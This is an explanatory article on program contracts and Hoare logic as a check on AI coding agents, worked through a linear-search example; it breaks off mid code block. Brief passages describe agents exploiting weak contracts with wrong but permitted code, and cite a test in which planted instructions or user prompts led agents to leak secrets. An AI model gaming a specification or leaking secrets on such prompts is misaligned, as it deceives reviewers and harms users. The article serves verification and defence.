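# Preconditions and postconditions as a check on AI coding agents

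## What do a precondition and a postcondition say about a program?

A precondition is a statement that must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition is one that must be true once it has finished. A routine that looks up a customer's balance might have the precondition that the customer exists and the postcondition that the number it returns equals the balance on file. Together with any limits on side effects, such as a list of the variables the code may change, these conditions form a contract, which formally specifies what the code must achieve but not how.

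The idea dates from the 1960s and has drawn new attention because coding agents produce more code than people can read. These agents are language models that write, run and revise code over many steps, with access to files and tools. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews.) The company reached the target in the tenth month, but the load on each reviewer also doubled. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites one developer's account, from a study by Lyu and colleagues, of weekly commits growing from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Only part of the gain reaches users. MIT Sloan reports figures from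 Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) of up to 180% more coding activity but 30% more releases, a gap the paper attributes to human bottlenecks.

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) assumes that review is now the bottleneck and proposes that engineers stop reading implementations. They would instead check a formal specification of perhaps 25 lines, and a small trusted program would check a proof that the code meets it. The proposal depends on how much so short a specification can guarantee about the code. The logic for answering that question is more than fifty years old.

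### The Hoare triple and its rules

In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) attached a proposition to each arrow of a flowchart, to be true whenever the program passed along that arrow. Each box can then be checked separately by showing that if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out must be true as well. If every box passes, it follows by induction on the number of steps that when the proposition at the start is true, the proposition at the end will be true when the program gets there.

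Two years later, Tony Hoare extended the method from flowcharts to ordinary program text in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). His notation, in its modern form, is the Hoare triple {P} S {Q}, which means that if the precondition P holds before the program S runs, and S finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. For example, {x = 5} x := x * 2 {x > 0} is a true triple, where ":=" stores the value on the right in the variable on the left. Le Goues (2020) uses this example in *Axiomatic Semantics and Hoare-style Verification* to show that a true triple can give little information. The postcondition x = 10 would also be true, and it is stronger, meaning that it implies x > 0 and also gives the exact value of x.

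Each kind of statement in a simple language has its own rule for deriving triples.

| Statement | Rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assignment | `{P with t in place of x} x := t {P}` | `{y + 1 > 0} x := y + 1 {x > 0}` |
| Sequence | From `{P} S1 {R}` and `{R} S2 {Q}`, conclude `{P} S1; S2 {Q}` | `{y = 3} x := y; x := x + 1 {x = 4}` |
| Conditional | From `{P and B} S1 {Q}` and `{P and not B} S2 {Q}`, conclude `{P} if B then S1 else S2 {Q}` | `{true} if x ≥ y then m := x else m := y {m ≥ x and m ≥ y}` |
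| Loop | From `{P and B} S {P}`, conclude `{P} while B do S {P and not B}` | `{i ≤ n} while i < n do i := i + 1 {i ≤ n and not i < n}` |

The assignment rule surprises most people at first because it works backwards, from the postcondition to the precondition. For x > 0 to hold after x := y + 1, y + 1 > 0 must hold before it, which is the postcondition with x replaced by y + 1. In the sequence example, the linking statement R is x = 3, which is the postcondition of the first assignment and the precondition of the second.

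A fifth rule, the rule of consequence, lets the others be combined. Anyone who has proved a triple may replace its precondition with a stronger statement and its postcondition with a weaker one. The conditional example needs this rule. For the branch m := x, substitution turns the postcondition into "x ≥ x and x ≥ y". The first condition is always true and the test has established the second, so the branch is correct. The other branch is proved correct in the same way. Hoare's 1969 paper has no rule for conditionals, although Floyd had already given the matching condition for a branch in a flowchart. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace a rule for conditionals in program text to work by Lauer in 1971.

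### Loops, and programs that never finish

A loop may run any number of times, so nobody can write out a separate proof step for each pass. The loop rule instead uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and after every pass. In the rule, it is the P that appears on both sides of the loop body. Finding an invariant takes some thought. According to the University of Maryland course text *Hoare Logic, Part II*, it must be weak enough to follow from what is true at the start, strong enough to imply the postcondition at the end, and preserved by each pass.

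Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with all variables ranging over the nonnegative integers:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r - y;  q := 1 + q
```

The invariant is x = r + y·q. It holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, so r + y·q stays the same. When dividing 17 by 5, for instance, the pair (r, q) goes from (17, 0) to (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q is 17 every time. The loop stops when its test "y ≤ r" is false, so r is then smaller than y. Together with the invariant, that makes q the quotient and r the remainder.

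The proof needs no precondition and holds even when y is 0, although r then never shrinks and the program runs forever. The proof is still valid because the triple guarantees a right result only *if* the program finishes, which is called partial correctness. Hoare named the missing proof of termination as a deficiency of the system. Total correctness also requires that the program finish. The difference matters when checking an agent's code against a contract, because a program that loops forever satisfies every postcondition under partial correctness.

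Floyd described the standard way to prove that a program terminates, which is to find a quantity that every step decreases and that cannot decrease forever. For the division program, Apt and Olderog strengthen the precondition to x ≥ 0 and y > 0 and use the remainder r as that quantity. It starts at x, never drops below zero, and falls by y on every pass through the loop.

### From a program to proof obligations

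Hoare's rules serve to check a proof that somebody already has. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, turned them into something closer to a calculation. His weakest precondition, written wp(S, R), is the condition on the starting state that is both necessary and sufficient for S to finish with R true. Termination is part of the definition. For statements without loops one can compute it from the end of the program towards the beginning (the conditional is here in the form Le Goues gives, and "⇒" means "implies"):

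```
wp(x := E, R)                = R with E in place of x
wp(S1; S2, R)                = wp(S1, wp(S2, R))
wp(if B then S1 else S2, R)  = (B ⇒ wp(S1, R)) and (not B ⇒ wp(S2, R))
```

Dijkstra gives a small example of deriving code from a postcondition. The program must set m to the larger of x and y, so the postcondition R is that m equals x or y, and that m ≥ x and m ≥ y. Substituting x for m in R and simplifying leaves x ≥ y, so the assignment m := x is right exactly when x ≥ y, and the program should test for that first. The same calculation for m := y gives y ≥ x. Together, the two assignments with their tests cover every case.

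To check code that somebody else has written, one computes the weakest precondition of the whole program and shows that the stated precondition implies it. This implication, called a proof obligation, is a single logical statement about things such as numbers and arrays. It contains no program code, so a mathematician could settle it without knowing any programming language.

Dijkstra defined a loop's weakest precondition as the condition that the loop finishes correctly within *some* number of passes, but this is hard to compute with, so in practice somebody supplies an invariant. Le Goues lists three obligations that then have to be proved: the invariant holds on entry, the loop body preserves it, and the invariant plus the failed loop test imply the postcondition. A fourth obligation, for termination, requires a quantity that decreases with each pass.

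A true loop invariant can easily be too weak to prove the postcondition. Le Goues works through a program that computes nᵐ by multiplying r by n while i < m, with i counting up from 0. The invariant r = nⁱ holds throughout, but on exit the failed test gives only i ≥ m, and the postcondition r = nᵐ needs i = m. Adding i ≤ m to the invariant completes the proof without any change to the program or its contract.

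Floyd described this division of labour in 1967, before Dijkstra's paper. He pointed out that a programmer might tag only the entrances of a program and one point in each innermost loop, and leave the rest to a mechanical theorem prover. A tool that does this is now called a verifier. Apt and Olderog explain that no proof system can prove all the true statements of arithmetic, so any verifier will leave some true obligations unproved. A failed proof is therefore a reason to look again, but the program may not have a bug.

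### A worked example: Find

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, illustrate these pieces with a small routine called Find, which looks for a value x in an array a. Its contract has three clauses. Below, n is the length of the array, whose positions run from 0 to n − 1. The word "requires" introduces the precondition and "ensures" the postcondition, a convention of several verification languages. (Filliâtre, in *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, uses the same words to restate Floyd's program for summing an array.)

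```
Find(a, x) returns i
    requires true
    ensures  0 ≤ i ≤ n                                (clause 1)
    ensures  i < n ⇒ a[i] = x                         (clause 2)
    ensures  for every k: 0 ≤ k < i ⇒ a[k] ≠ x        (clause 3)

    i := 0;
    while i < n and a[i] ≠ x do
        i := i + 1
```

Clause 1 keeps the answer between 0 and the length n, inclusive. Clause 2 requires any answer below n to be a position where x occurs. Clause 3 rules out an earlier occurrence. If the answer is n, clause 3 covers the whole array, so n means "not found". For the array [7, 4, 9, 4], Find must return 1 when x is 4, and 4 (the length) when x is 5. Together, the three clauses allow exactly one answer for every array and x: the first position of x, or n if there is none. The precondition "true" places no requirements on the caller, so the array may be empty or unsorted.

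The code is a linear search. Ma and colleagues write it with a return statement inside the loop. Here the comparison with x is in the loop test instead, so that the four rules above are enough. The test reads a[i] only if i < n, so it never reads past the end of the array.

The proof uses the invariant that 0 ≤ i ≤ n and a[k] ≠ x for every k with 0 ≤ k < i. This means that the search has stayed within the array's bounds and every element before position i differs from x.

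The assignment i := 0 comes just before the loop, so to check the invariant on entry, we use the assignment rule to replace i by 0 in it. We must then prove that 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n and that a[k] ≠ x for every k with 0 ≤ k < 0. The first condition holds because n is a length and so is never negative, and the second holds because no k satisfies 0 ≤ k < 0.

Now suppose the invariant holds and the loop makes another pass. The loop test has just succeeded, so i < n and a[i] ≠ x. The body is i := i + 1, so substituting i + 1 for i in the invariant gives the condition that must hold before the body runs: 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n, and a[k] ≠ x for every k with 0 ≤ k < i + 1. Since i and n are whole numbers, i < n gives i + 1 ≤ n. If k is below i, a[k] ≠ x follows from the invariant, and if k equals i, it follows from the loop test.

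When the loop ends, the invariant still holds and the loop test is false. Clauses 1 and 3 are the two halves of the invariant. For clause 2, suppose i < n. The test "i < n and a[i] ≠ x" is false although its first half is true, so its second half must be false, which means a[i] = x. This proves partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that the loop ends, and it does because the invariant implies that n − i is never negative and each pass lowers it by one.

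This argument covers every array of every length. It took four short obligations, and only the choice of invariant required any cleverness. Ma and colleagues sort the obligations that verifiers generate into five kinds: postconditions, preconditions of any routine the code calls, safety conditions such as array bounds, loop invariants, and termination. Find has all of these except the second, because it calls no routines.

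### Who owes what to whom

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, named this pair of formulas a contract and interpreted it as an ordinary business agreement, the reading that working programmers know best. In Meyer's example, a client in Paris hires a courier. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each party's obligation is a benefit to the other. The courier need not worry about packages that are too big or unpaid for, and the client need not care about the route.

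In software, the client is the code that calls a routine, and the supplier is the routine. The client is responsible for the precondition and the supplier for the postcondition. If the precondition is false when the call happens, the bug is in the caller. If the precondition was true and the postcondition fails, the bug is in the routine. In Meyer's scheme a broken clause is always a bug, so unusual cases should be handled in the code as ordinary branches. Find handles a missing x this way, since "not found" is a legitimate result with its own value, n.

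A variant of Find shows how a precondition can move duties from the routine to its caller. Suppose someone replaces the linear search with a faster binary search, which checks the middle element and discards half of the remaining array at each step. This works only on sorted arrays, so the precondition becomes that a is in ascending order. A caller then passes in [9, 4, 7] and asks for 9. The search checks 4, discards everything to its left because 9 is greater than 4, finds only 7 on the right, and returns 3, meaning "not found", although 9 is in the first position. The answer is wrong, but the routine is still correct because, as Le Goues notes, a function may behave in any way if its client has not met the precondition.

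Meyer argues against defensive programming, which would have the routine check for sortedness anyway as a precaution, because redundant checks add code, and more code means more that can go wrong. A condition should be either in the precondition or in a test inside the body, never in both. How strong to make the precondition is a practical decision, since a stronger one makes the routine easier to write but requires more of its callers.

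All this assumes that a caller can read the contract without reading the code. Eiffel, the programming language built around Meyer's theory, has a command called "short" that shows a routine's name, arguments, comment, precondition and postcondition, but not its body. Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule makes this view sufficient. Under the rule, a caller who meets the stated precondition is entitled to the stated result, and the implementation may not add other conditions.

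This is why the contract belongs to the interface, the part of a routine that its callers rely on. Hoare observed in 1969 that it is always valid to replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion. Find could instead start with i at n, scan the array backwards, and set i to each position where x occurs. The last position it records is the first occurrence, so all three clauses still hold and no caller has to change. The loop invariant does have to change, because it is part of the body and its proof and describes how this particular loop makes progress.

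Replacement may also work in only one direction. Meyer explains this for inheritance, where a class can supply its own version of a routine it inherits. The new version may require less of its callers or deliver more to them, but it may not require more or deliver less, because callers were written to rely on the original contract. The sorted-array search therefore cannot replace the linear one. It satisfies the same three "ensures" clauses, but callers that pass unsorted arrays, which the old contract allowed, would start to get wrong answers.

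Since the contract does not refer to the body, it can be written first. Apt and Olderog count this among the lasting effects of Hoare's system, which encourages programmers to fix the precondition and postcondition and then look for a program that satisfies them. One person can write the contract and another the program. In Ma and colleagues' code-generation task, a language model receives the three clauses of Find with an empty body and has to write the code and the invariants.

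## Which programs does a contract allow, and what can it not forbid?

A contract accepts some pairs of input and output and rejects the rest. For the value 4 in the array [7, 4, 9, 4], Find's contract accepts the answer 1 and rejects the answer 3, because position 3 holds a 4 but not the first one. Mathematicians call the set of accepted pairs a relation. *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (Meyer and Weber, 2025) builds a theory of programming on this idea. It defines a contract as a set of permitted starting states (the precondition) and a relation between starting and final states (the postcondition). Meyer and Weber define a program the same way, because they regard the difference between a program and a contract as one of viewpoint. For example, an assignment is code to an application programmer but a specification to a compiler writer.

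A program meets a contract if, for every input the precondition permits, it produces an output the postcondition accepts. A coding agent working to the contract may deliver any such program. The user usually has only one or a few behaviours in mind. How useful the contract is depends on which other behaviours it allows, and for very small inputs one can count them.

### Counting what Find's contract permits

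Suppose the input is an array of length 3 whose elements are all 0 or 1, and x is 1. There are eight such arrays. Assume for now that the routine always finishes, doesn't change the array, and returns 0, 1, 2 or 3, where 3 means "not found". Its behaviour is then a function from the eight arrays to the four possible answers, and there are 4⁸ = 65,536 such functions. Clause 1 permits all of them because it requires only that the answer lie between 0 and 3.

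The other two clauses narrow the choice for each array separately:

| Array | Clauses 1 and 2 | Clauses 1 and 3 | All three clauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0, 0, 0] | 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| [0, 0, 1] | 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
| [0, 1, 0] | 1, 3 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| [1, 0, 0] | 0, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 1, 1] | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| [1, 0, 1] | 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| [1, 1, 0] | 0, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| [1, 1, 1] | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |

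A function may pick any allowed answer for each array, so we multiply the numbers of choices to count the permitted functions. Clauses 1 and 2 together permit 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 864. Clause 2 has removed almost 99% of the functions, but an agent needs only one wrong function that is still permitted to exploit the contract. One such function returns 3, meaning "not found", for every array, including [1, 1, 1]. It never violates clause 2, because that clause restricts only answers below 3.

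Clauses 1 and 3 together permit 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 48 functions. That is far fewer than 864, but one of the 48 always returns 0, which is no more useful. The count measures how much freedom the clauses leave, not how harmful that freedom is. All three clauses together allow one answer for each array, so only one function remains.

Suppose the contract also has the precondition that the array is in ascending order. The four sorted arrays, [0, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1], still have one allowed answer each. The routine may now return any of four values for each of the other four arrays, so the number of permitted functions rises from 1 to 1⁴ × 4⁴ = 256. All but one of these functions give a wrong answer for some unsorted array, but no caller will get a wrong answer if every caller passes sorted arrays. The extra freedom makes a fast binary search acceptable.

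### Stricter contracts

One contract *refines* another if it accepts at least the same inputs and, on those inputs, allows no output that the other rules out. Hehner (1999), in *Specifications, Programs, and Total Correctness*, gives a condition that amounts to the following, for a contract with precondition R and postcondition S that refines one with precondition P and postcondition Q:

```
P ⇒ R     and     (P and S) ⇒ Q
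```

Any program that meets the stricter contract also meets the looser one. Find without a precondition refines Find for sorted arrays, so the one function it permits is among the 256 that Find for sorted arrays permits. For a single program, this is the rule of consequence, which *Theory of Programs* (2015) states as a theorem about contracts.

A contract can become stricter by covering more inputs and allowing fewer outputs at the same time. *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhacements* (2016) has an example with the states 0 to 3. The looser contract covers only inputs 1 and 2, and allows outputs 0, 1 or 2 from 1, and 1, 2 or 3 from 2. The stricter one allows only 1 or 2 from either, and also covers input 0 (with outputs 0 or 1) and input 3 (with outputs 2 or 3). Counting as before, the looser contract permits 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 144 functions and the stricter one permits 2 × 2 × 2 × 2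 = 16, all of which are among the 144.

Strengthening a postcondition makes a contract stricter, but strengthening a precondition loosens it, because the code then has fewer inputs to get right. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates four mistakes with a task close to Find: return the leftmost position of k in a sorted array, or −1 if k is absent. In the table, "too weak" means that the contract accepts behaviour the user does not want, and "too strong" means that it rejects behaviour the user would accept.

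| Mistake | Effect on the permitted programs | The contract is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The precondition requires each element to exceed the one before | Code may return anything for [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | too weak |
| The precondition checks the array's length but not its order | Code must also work on [3, 2, 3], which rules out binary search | too strong |
| The postcondition omits the answer −1 | No code can succeed when k is absent | too strong |
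| The postcondition accepts any position of k | Code may return 3 for k = 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | too weak |

The first row is the most misleading because the extra condition makes the contract look more careful. The verifier still accepts correct programs, but it now also accepts programs that fail on every array with a repeated element.

### Contracts that permit everything or nothing

The loosest postcondition is "true", which every final state satisfies. Meyer and Weber call this contract Havoc. It permits all 65,536 functions on the small arrays, and under total correctness it requires only that the code finish.

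A precondition that is never true is looser still, because the contract then covers no inputs and every program meets it, including one that never stops. Few people would write "requires false", but they might write two reasonable-looking conditions that contradict each other, such as that an array is strictly ascending and that it contains some value twice. If a verifier also checks the callers, it catches the mistake at the first call, because the precondition can't be proved there. The mistake can go unnoticed if the routine is called only by people or unverified code.

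At the opposite extreme, a contract can accept an input but allow no output for it. Meyer and Weber call such a contract infeasible and prove that only feasible contracts have implementations, so no program can meet it under total correctness. Under partial correctness, a program that loops forever meets it, as it does any other contract.

Partial correctness therefore weakens good contracts too. If never finishing counts as a possible outcome, the full contract for Find allows two outcomes for each of the eight arrays, the right answer or no answer. It then permits 2⁸ = 256 behaviours, compared with 1 under total correctness.

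### What the code may change

The counts so far assumed that Find leaves the array alone, but none of its three clauses requires this. Consider the following program:

```
i := 0;
if n > 0 then a[0] := x
```

The program overwrites the first element with x and returns 0. If the postcondition refers to the array as it stands when the code finishes, all three clauses hold. The answer is between 0 and n, the element at position 0 equals x (unless the array is empty, when 0 correctly means "not found"), and there are no earlier positions to check. In the small example, a program can now change the array as well as return an answer. Each of the eight possible final arrays has one correct answer, so every starting array has eight acceptable outcomes, and the number of permitted functions rises from 1 to 8⁸ = 16,777,216.

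A frame condition closes this gap. It lists what the code may modify, and everything else must keep its old value. In a program with two variables, Hehner reads the assignment x := x + y as x′ = x + y *and* y′ = y, where the prime marks the final value. The second equation is easy to forget, and with a thousand variables there would be 999 of them. A separate notation that lists only the variables that may change is shorter. For Find, the frame condition is that the code may modify only i.

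With this addition, Find's contract fixes both the answer and the final state of the array for every input. It still permits infinitely many programs, including fast ones, slow ones, and ones that send the array to a third party while running. A plain precondition and postcondition describe only the start and the end of a run. Hehner says contracts of this form deal with "batch computations", and Meyer and Weber exclude operating systems and other continuously running programs from their definition. Extensions exist for most of what is missing, but each makes the contract or the proof harder to write.

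### Running time

Hehner's solution is to treat time as one more variable. The following loop halves x, rounding down, until it reaches 1, and the added variable t counts the passes:

```
while x ≠ 1 do
    x := x div 2;  t := t + 1
```

For x ≥ 1, the postcondition can now include t′ ≤ t + log₂ x. If x starts at 20, it becomes 10, 5, 2 and then 1 in four passes, which is within the bound of log₂ 20, about 4.3. The proof treats t like any other variable. Hehner argues that a time bound should replace total correctness. In Hehner's view, a guarantee of termination with no time limit is worthless because the user can never complain that the program has taken too long. That is somewhat overstated, since a termination proof does rule out accidental infinite loops, though it also allows a search that takes a million years.

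A variable like t, which exists only for the proof and disappears from the compiled program, is called a ghost variable. Morshtein, Ettinger and Tyszberowicz (2021), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Binary Search using Dafny*, used one to prove that binary search takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the array's length. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. One group of loop invariants was enough to prove the answer correct. Proving the time bound for this loop of about ten lines also required a recursive function that imitates the search and counts its steps, an invariant linking that function to t, and several auxiliary theorems, including one that logarithms increase.

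Their postcondition is also weaker than it looks. It requires only that t ≤ f(n) for *some* logarithmic function f. But t and n are fixed numbers in any one run, so f can always be the constant function f(m) = t, which qualifies because t ≤ t · log₂ m whenever m is at least 2. A linear search that takes n steps would therefore meet the same contract. The proof inside the routine establishes a bound of 2 log₂(n + 1) + 1 steps, and putting that formula in the postcondition would exclude linear search. The example shows that even people who know the subject well can miss a postcondition that is always true.

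Parallel programs need two measures, the total number of operations (the *work*) and the longest chain of operations that must run one after another (the *span*). In *A Separation Logic for Parallel Time Complexity with Work and Span Credits*, Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026) give the program a fixed number of credits for each. Each counted operation, called a tick, uses up one work credit and one span credit. When a task splits in two, the halves divide its work credits between them, because work adds up. Each half receives a full copy of the span credits, because the span depends only on the slower half. Only the task named on a copy can use it, so neither half can use the other's span credits. In their example, the work comes to 8k + 1 ticks and the span to 5k + 1, where k is the number of ticks in a short call.

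The proofs are in Rocq, a proof assistant in which people usually guide the proof themselves. The bound counts ticks rather than seconds, and the programmer decides which operations add a tick, so the bound excludes all other operations.

### The order of events

Some requirements concern what happens during a run. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give the example that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A program that writes to the network before reading the file could end in the same state as one that reads the file first. Telling them apart requires the *trace*, the sequence of states a program went through.

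The simplest extension is a history, a ghost variable holding a list of events. Each read or write adds an entry, and the postcondition can require that no network write come after a file read in the list. Hehner considers this no harder than adding a variable for time. The condition covers only events in the list, so every operation that reaches the outside world must have a contract that records it. A server that never stops has no final state in which to evaluate a postcondition, so the condition on the history has to be an invariant that holds after every step.

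Even an invariant cannot guarantee that every request will eventually get a reply. A server that never replies does not break the rule at any particular moment, because the reply might still come. Temporal logic can express such requirements with operators for "always", "eventually" and "leads to" (whenever P holds, Q holds then or later). *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) translates specifications of this kind from TLA+, a language engineers use to model distributed systems, into the Rust verifier Verus. Proofs about "eventually" usually rest on fairness assumptions, for instance that a system that remains able to send a reply will eventually send it. If the real system is not fair in this sense, the proof does not apply to it.

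These proofs are harder for language models too. On one version of the 40 test problems, the eleven models succeeded in 58 of 110 attempts at "eventually" properties, compared with 73 to 76 for each of three other kinds. The two strongest models solved every problem, so the difficulty may not last. A larger limitation is that Strelbytska and colleagues proved properties of a model of each system and left the link to the running code for future work.

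### Files and the network

A frame condition protects variables, but not files or networks, which are outside the program's memory. One could record every access to them in a history and prove a condition about that history. It takes less work to have the compiler check which outside resources a piece of code can reach.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in the programming language Scala 3. A capability is a value that grants access to something, such as a file or a network connection, and code without the value has no access. Each function's type lists the capabilities the function holds, and a function with an empty list is called pure. If a function writes to a file f, its type includes f, and the compiler rejects it wherever the surrounding code requires a pure function. Secret data comes in a wrapper that accepts only pure functions,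 so an agent's code can compute with the secret but cannot send it anywhere. If Find had to be pure, the version that mails the array to a stranger would not compile.

They tested this on two models, with 131 trials each, in which either planted instructions or the user prompted an agent to reveal secrets. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 of the 11 trials where the user asked for them directly or under a pretext, and MiniMax M2.5 did so in 8. The agents performed nearly as well this way. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with the typed interface and 43.3% with ordinary tools.

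The approach needed a reusable library of about 1,000 lines, plus a few hundred lines for each of the customer-service domains in another benchmark. Agents must also write in a restricted part of Scala, without unchecked type casts or reflection, since these could hide a capability from the compiler. The guarantee doesn't cover external programs, which can do whatever the operating system allows if the agent may run them. Capabilities also don't ensure that an answer is correct. A pure Find could still return "not found" every time, so capabilities can supplement a postcondition but not replace it.

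### Comparing several runs

A program can also leak information through an output that the contract explicitly allows. Suppose Find can read a secret bit h that is unrelated to the search, and its contract has only clauses 1 and 2. For the array [1, 1, 0], the contract allows the answers 0, 1 and 3. A program could return 0 when h is 0 and 1 when h is 1. Every run meets the contract, but anyone who sees the answer learns h. Over all eight small arrays, a program may use any of the 864 functions when h is 0 and any of them when h is 1, so there are 864² = 746,496 combinations. Only 864 of these ignore h.

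Clause 3 would stop this leak, because it leaves no choice for the secret to influence. But many useful contracts do leave a choice, such as one that lets a route planner return any of several equally short routes. The user wants *noninterference*, which means that two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, whatever the secrets are. Judging this takes more than one run. An answer of 1 for [1, 1, 0] is suspicious only if the same array gives a different answer when h changes.

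Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this kind *hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *sets* of traces, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all its traces together. Another example is an average response time below one second over all runs, since one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) adds requirements about robustness and about what the participants in a system know.

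Hyperproperties can also be exceptions to the rule that a stricter contract is safe to substitute. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit h, choosing arbitrarily. Its set of possible outputs does not depend on h, because 0 and 1 are always possible. A system that always outputs h is a valid refinement, because it does nothing the original could not do, but it reveals the secret every time. Clarkson and Schneider also show that some hyperproperties still hold after refinement, including the form of noninterference that requires two runs with the same public inputs to look the same to an outsider.

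A verifier for single runs can check that form with a trick called self-composition. One makes a second copy of the program, renames all its variables, and runs the copies one after the other. Dardinier and Müller (2023), in *Hyper Hoare Logic*, use a small leaky program, where l is public and h secret:

```
P:    if h > 0  then l := 1  else l := 0
P2:   if h2 > 0 then l2 := 1 else l2 := 0

Required:   {l = l2}  P; P2  {l = l2}
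```

This is an ordinary Hoare triple about a longer program. It is false here, because h = 1 and h2 = 0 lead to l = 1 and l2 = 0. Dardinier and Müller's own logic avoids the copy by letting preconditions and postconditions refer to sets of states. Noninterference then means that if all starting states agree on l, all final states do too.

According to *Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations* (2024), self-composition is sound and complete in theory, but in practice it may require proofs that are very demanding for verification tools. Researchers have therefore developed versions that run the two copies in lockstep, one loop pass at a time. Some properties need more than two copies. Dardinier and Müller count three for transitivity and four for associativity.

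Copying may not be enough for programs that make random choices. If a program adds an arbitrary integer to h and publishes the sum, the sum reveals nothing certain about h, yet two runs with the same public input can publish different numbers. A suitable definition of secrecy requires that for any two runs there exists a third with the secret of one and the public output of the other. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) explains that plain self-composition cannot handle this mixture of "for all" and "there exists". Dardinier and Müller's logic can express it.

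### Timing leaks

A program can keep a secret out of its output and still reveal it through its running time. *DALC-CT* (Njungle and Kayang, 2026) mentions comparing cryptographic keys as an operation where small time differences can expose the key. Find's linear search has the same weakness. It makes exactly i passes, so anyone who times it can estimate the answer without seeing it.

An upper bound on time does not help, because a search that stops early stays within a limit of n passes. The contract has to compare runs again. It can do this with a ghost counter in each copy of the program and a requirement that the counters agree at the end if the public inputs agree. For Find with a secret array of known length, this rules out the linear search. The version that scans the whole array backwards always makes n passes, so it meets the contract if the counter tracks only passes. But it performs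 an extra assignment at every match, so a count of individual instructions would still reveal how often x occurs. To remove that difference too, the program must do the same work whether or not there is a match, and every search then takes as long as the slowest one.

A proof about the source code also depends on the compiler not adding a shortcut. Njungle and Kayang instead run the compiled program, record the machine instructions it executes, and compare the mix of instructions between runs. Their tool found all the problems in a set of well-known examples, but it covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Two runs with the same mix of instructions can also take different times if a secret determines which memory addresses they read.

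## How is code checked against a contract?

A contract limits a coding agent only if something checks the agent's code against it. A team can test the code on chosen inputs before accepting it, leave the contract's conditions in the program and check them whenever it runs (run-time checking), or prove that the code meets the contract. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that tests cover finitely many inputs, run-time checks cover each execution as it happens, and proofs cover all possible inputs.

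Tests and proofs come before delivery, so code that fails them is rejected. With run-time checks alone, the agent can deliver any program, and the checks limit only what that program can do while it runs.

| Method | What a pass establishes | What happens to wrong code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | The code is right on the inputs tried | Rejected if a test happens to trigger the error |
| Run-time checks | This run met the conditions | Delivered, but stops when it breaks a condition |
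| Proof | The code is right on every permitted input | Rejected, along with some right code that nobody managed to prove |

Suppose an agent writes Find with a small slip in the loop test, i < n − 1 where it should have i < n:

```
i := 0;
while i < n - 1 and a[i] ≠ x do
    i := i + 1
```

The loop now stops at the last element without comparing it with x. The answer is still right if x is in the array, but if x is missing, the program returns n − 1 instead of n. For the array [7, 4, 9, 4] and x = 5, it returns 3, which breaks clause 2 because position 3 holds a 4.

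Testing finds this bug easily, because almost any array without x exposes it. A script can generate arrays, run Find and evaluate the three clauses on each result, so nobody has to work out the expected answers. Testing can miss a rarer bug, such as a Find that always returns "not found" when x is 1,234,567 but otherwise works. If x is a 32-bit number, a million tests with random values of x have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that value.

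A run-time check of clause 2 would not prevent the agent from delivering the faulty loop, but it would stop the program before it returned 3 for the missing 5. If the program checks all three clauses on every call, its callers get either a right answer or none. This is partial correctness, which a program that always stopped without returning an answer would also satisfy.

### From annotated code to a verdict

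The agent can try to get the faulty loop verified by supplying the invariant from the correct version, which is that 0 ≤ i ≤ n and a[k] ≠ x for every k with 0 ≤ k < i. The verifier then generates the proof obligations.

| Obligation | What has to follow | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loop entry | The invariant holds when i is 0 | proved |
| Each pass | If the invariant and loop test hold, the invariant holds for i + 1 | proved |
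| Array bounds | Whenever the code reads a[i], 0 ≤ i < n | proved |
| Termination | n − i falls with each pass and never drops below 0 | proved |
| Clauses 1 and 3 | They follow from the invariant | proved |
| Clause 2 | It follows from the invariant and the failed loop test | not proved |

The verdicts come from an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions on numbers, arrays and similar objects. To prove a statement, the verifier asks the solver for a case in which the statement is false. For clause 2 the list is:

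```
0 ≤ i ≤ n
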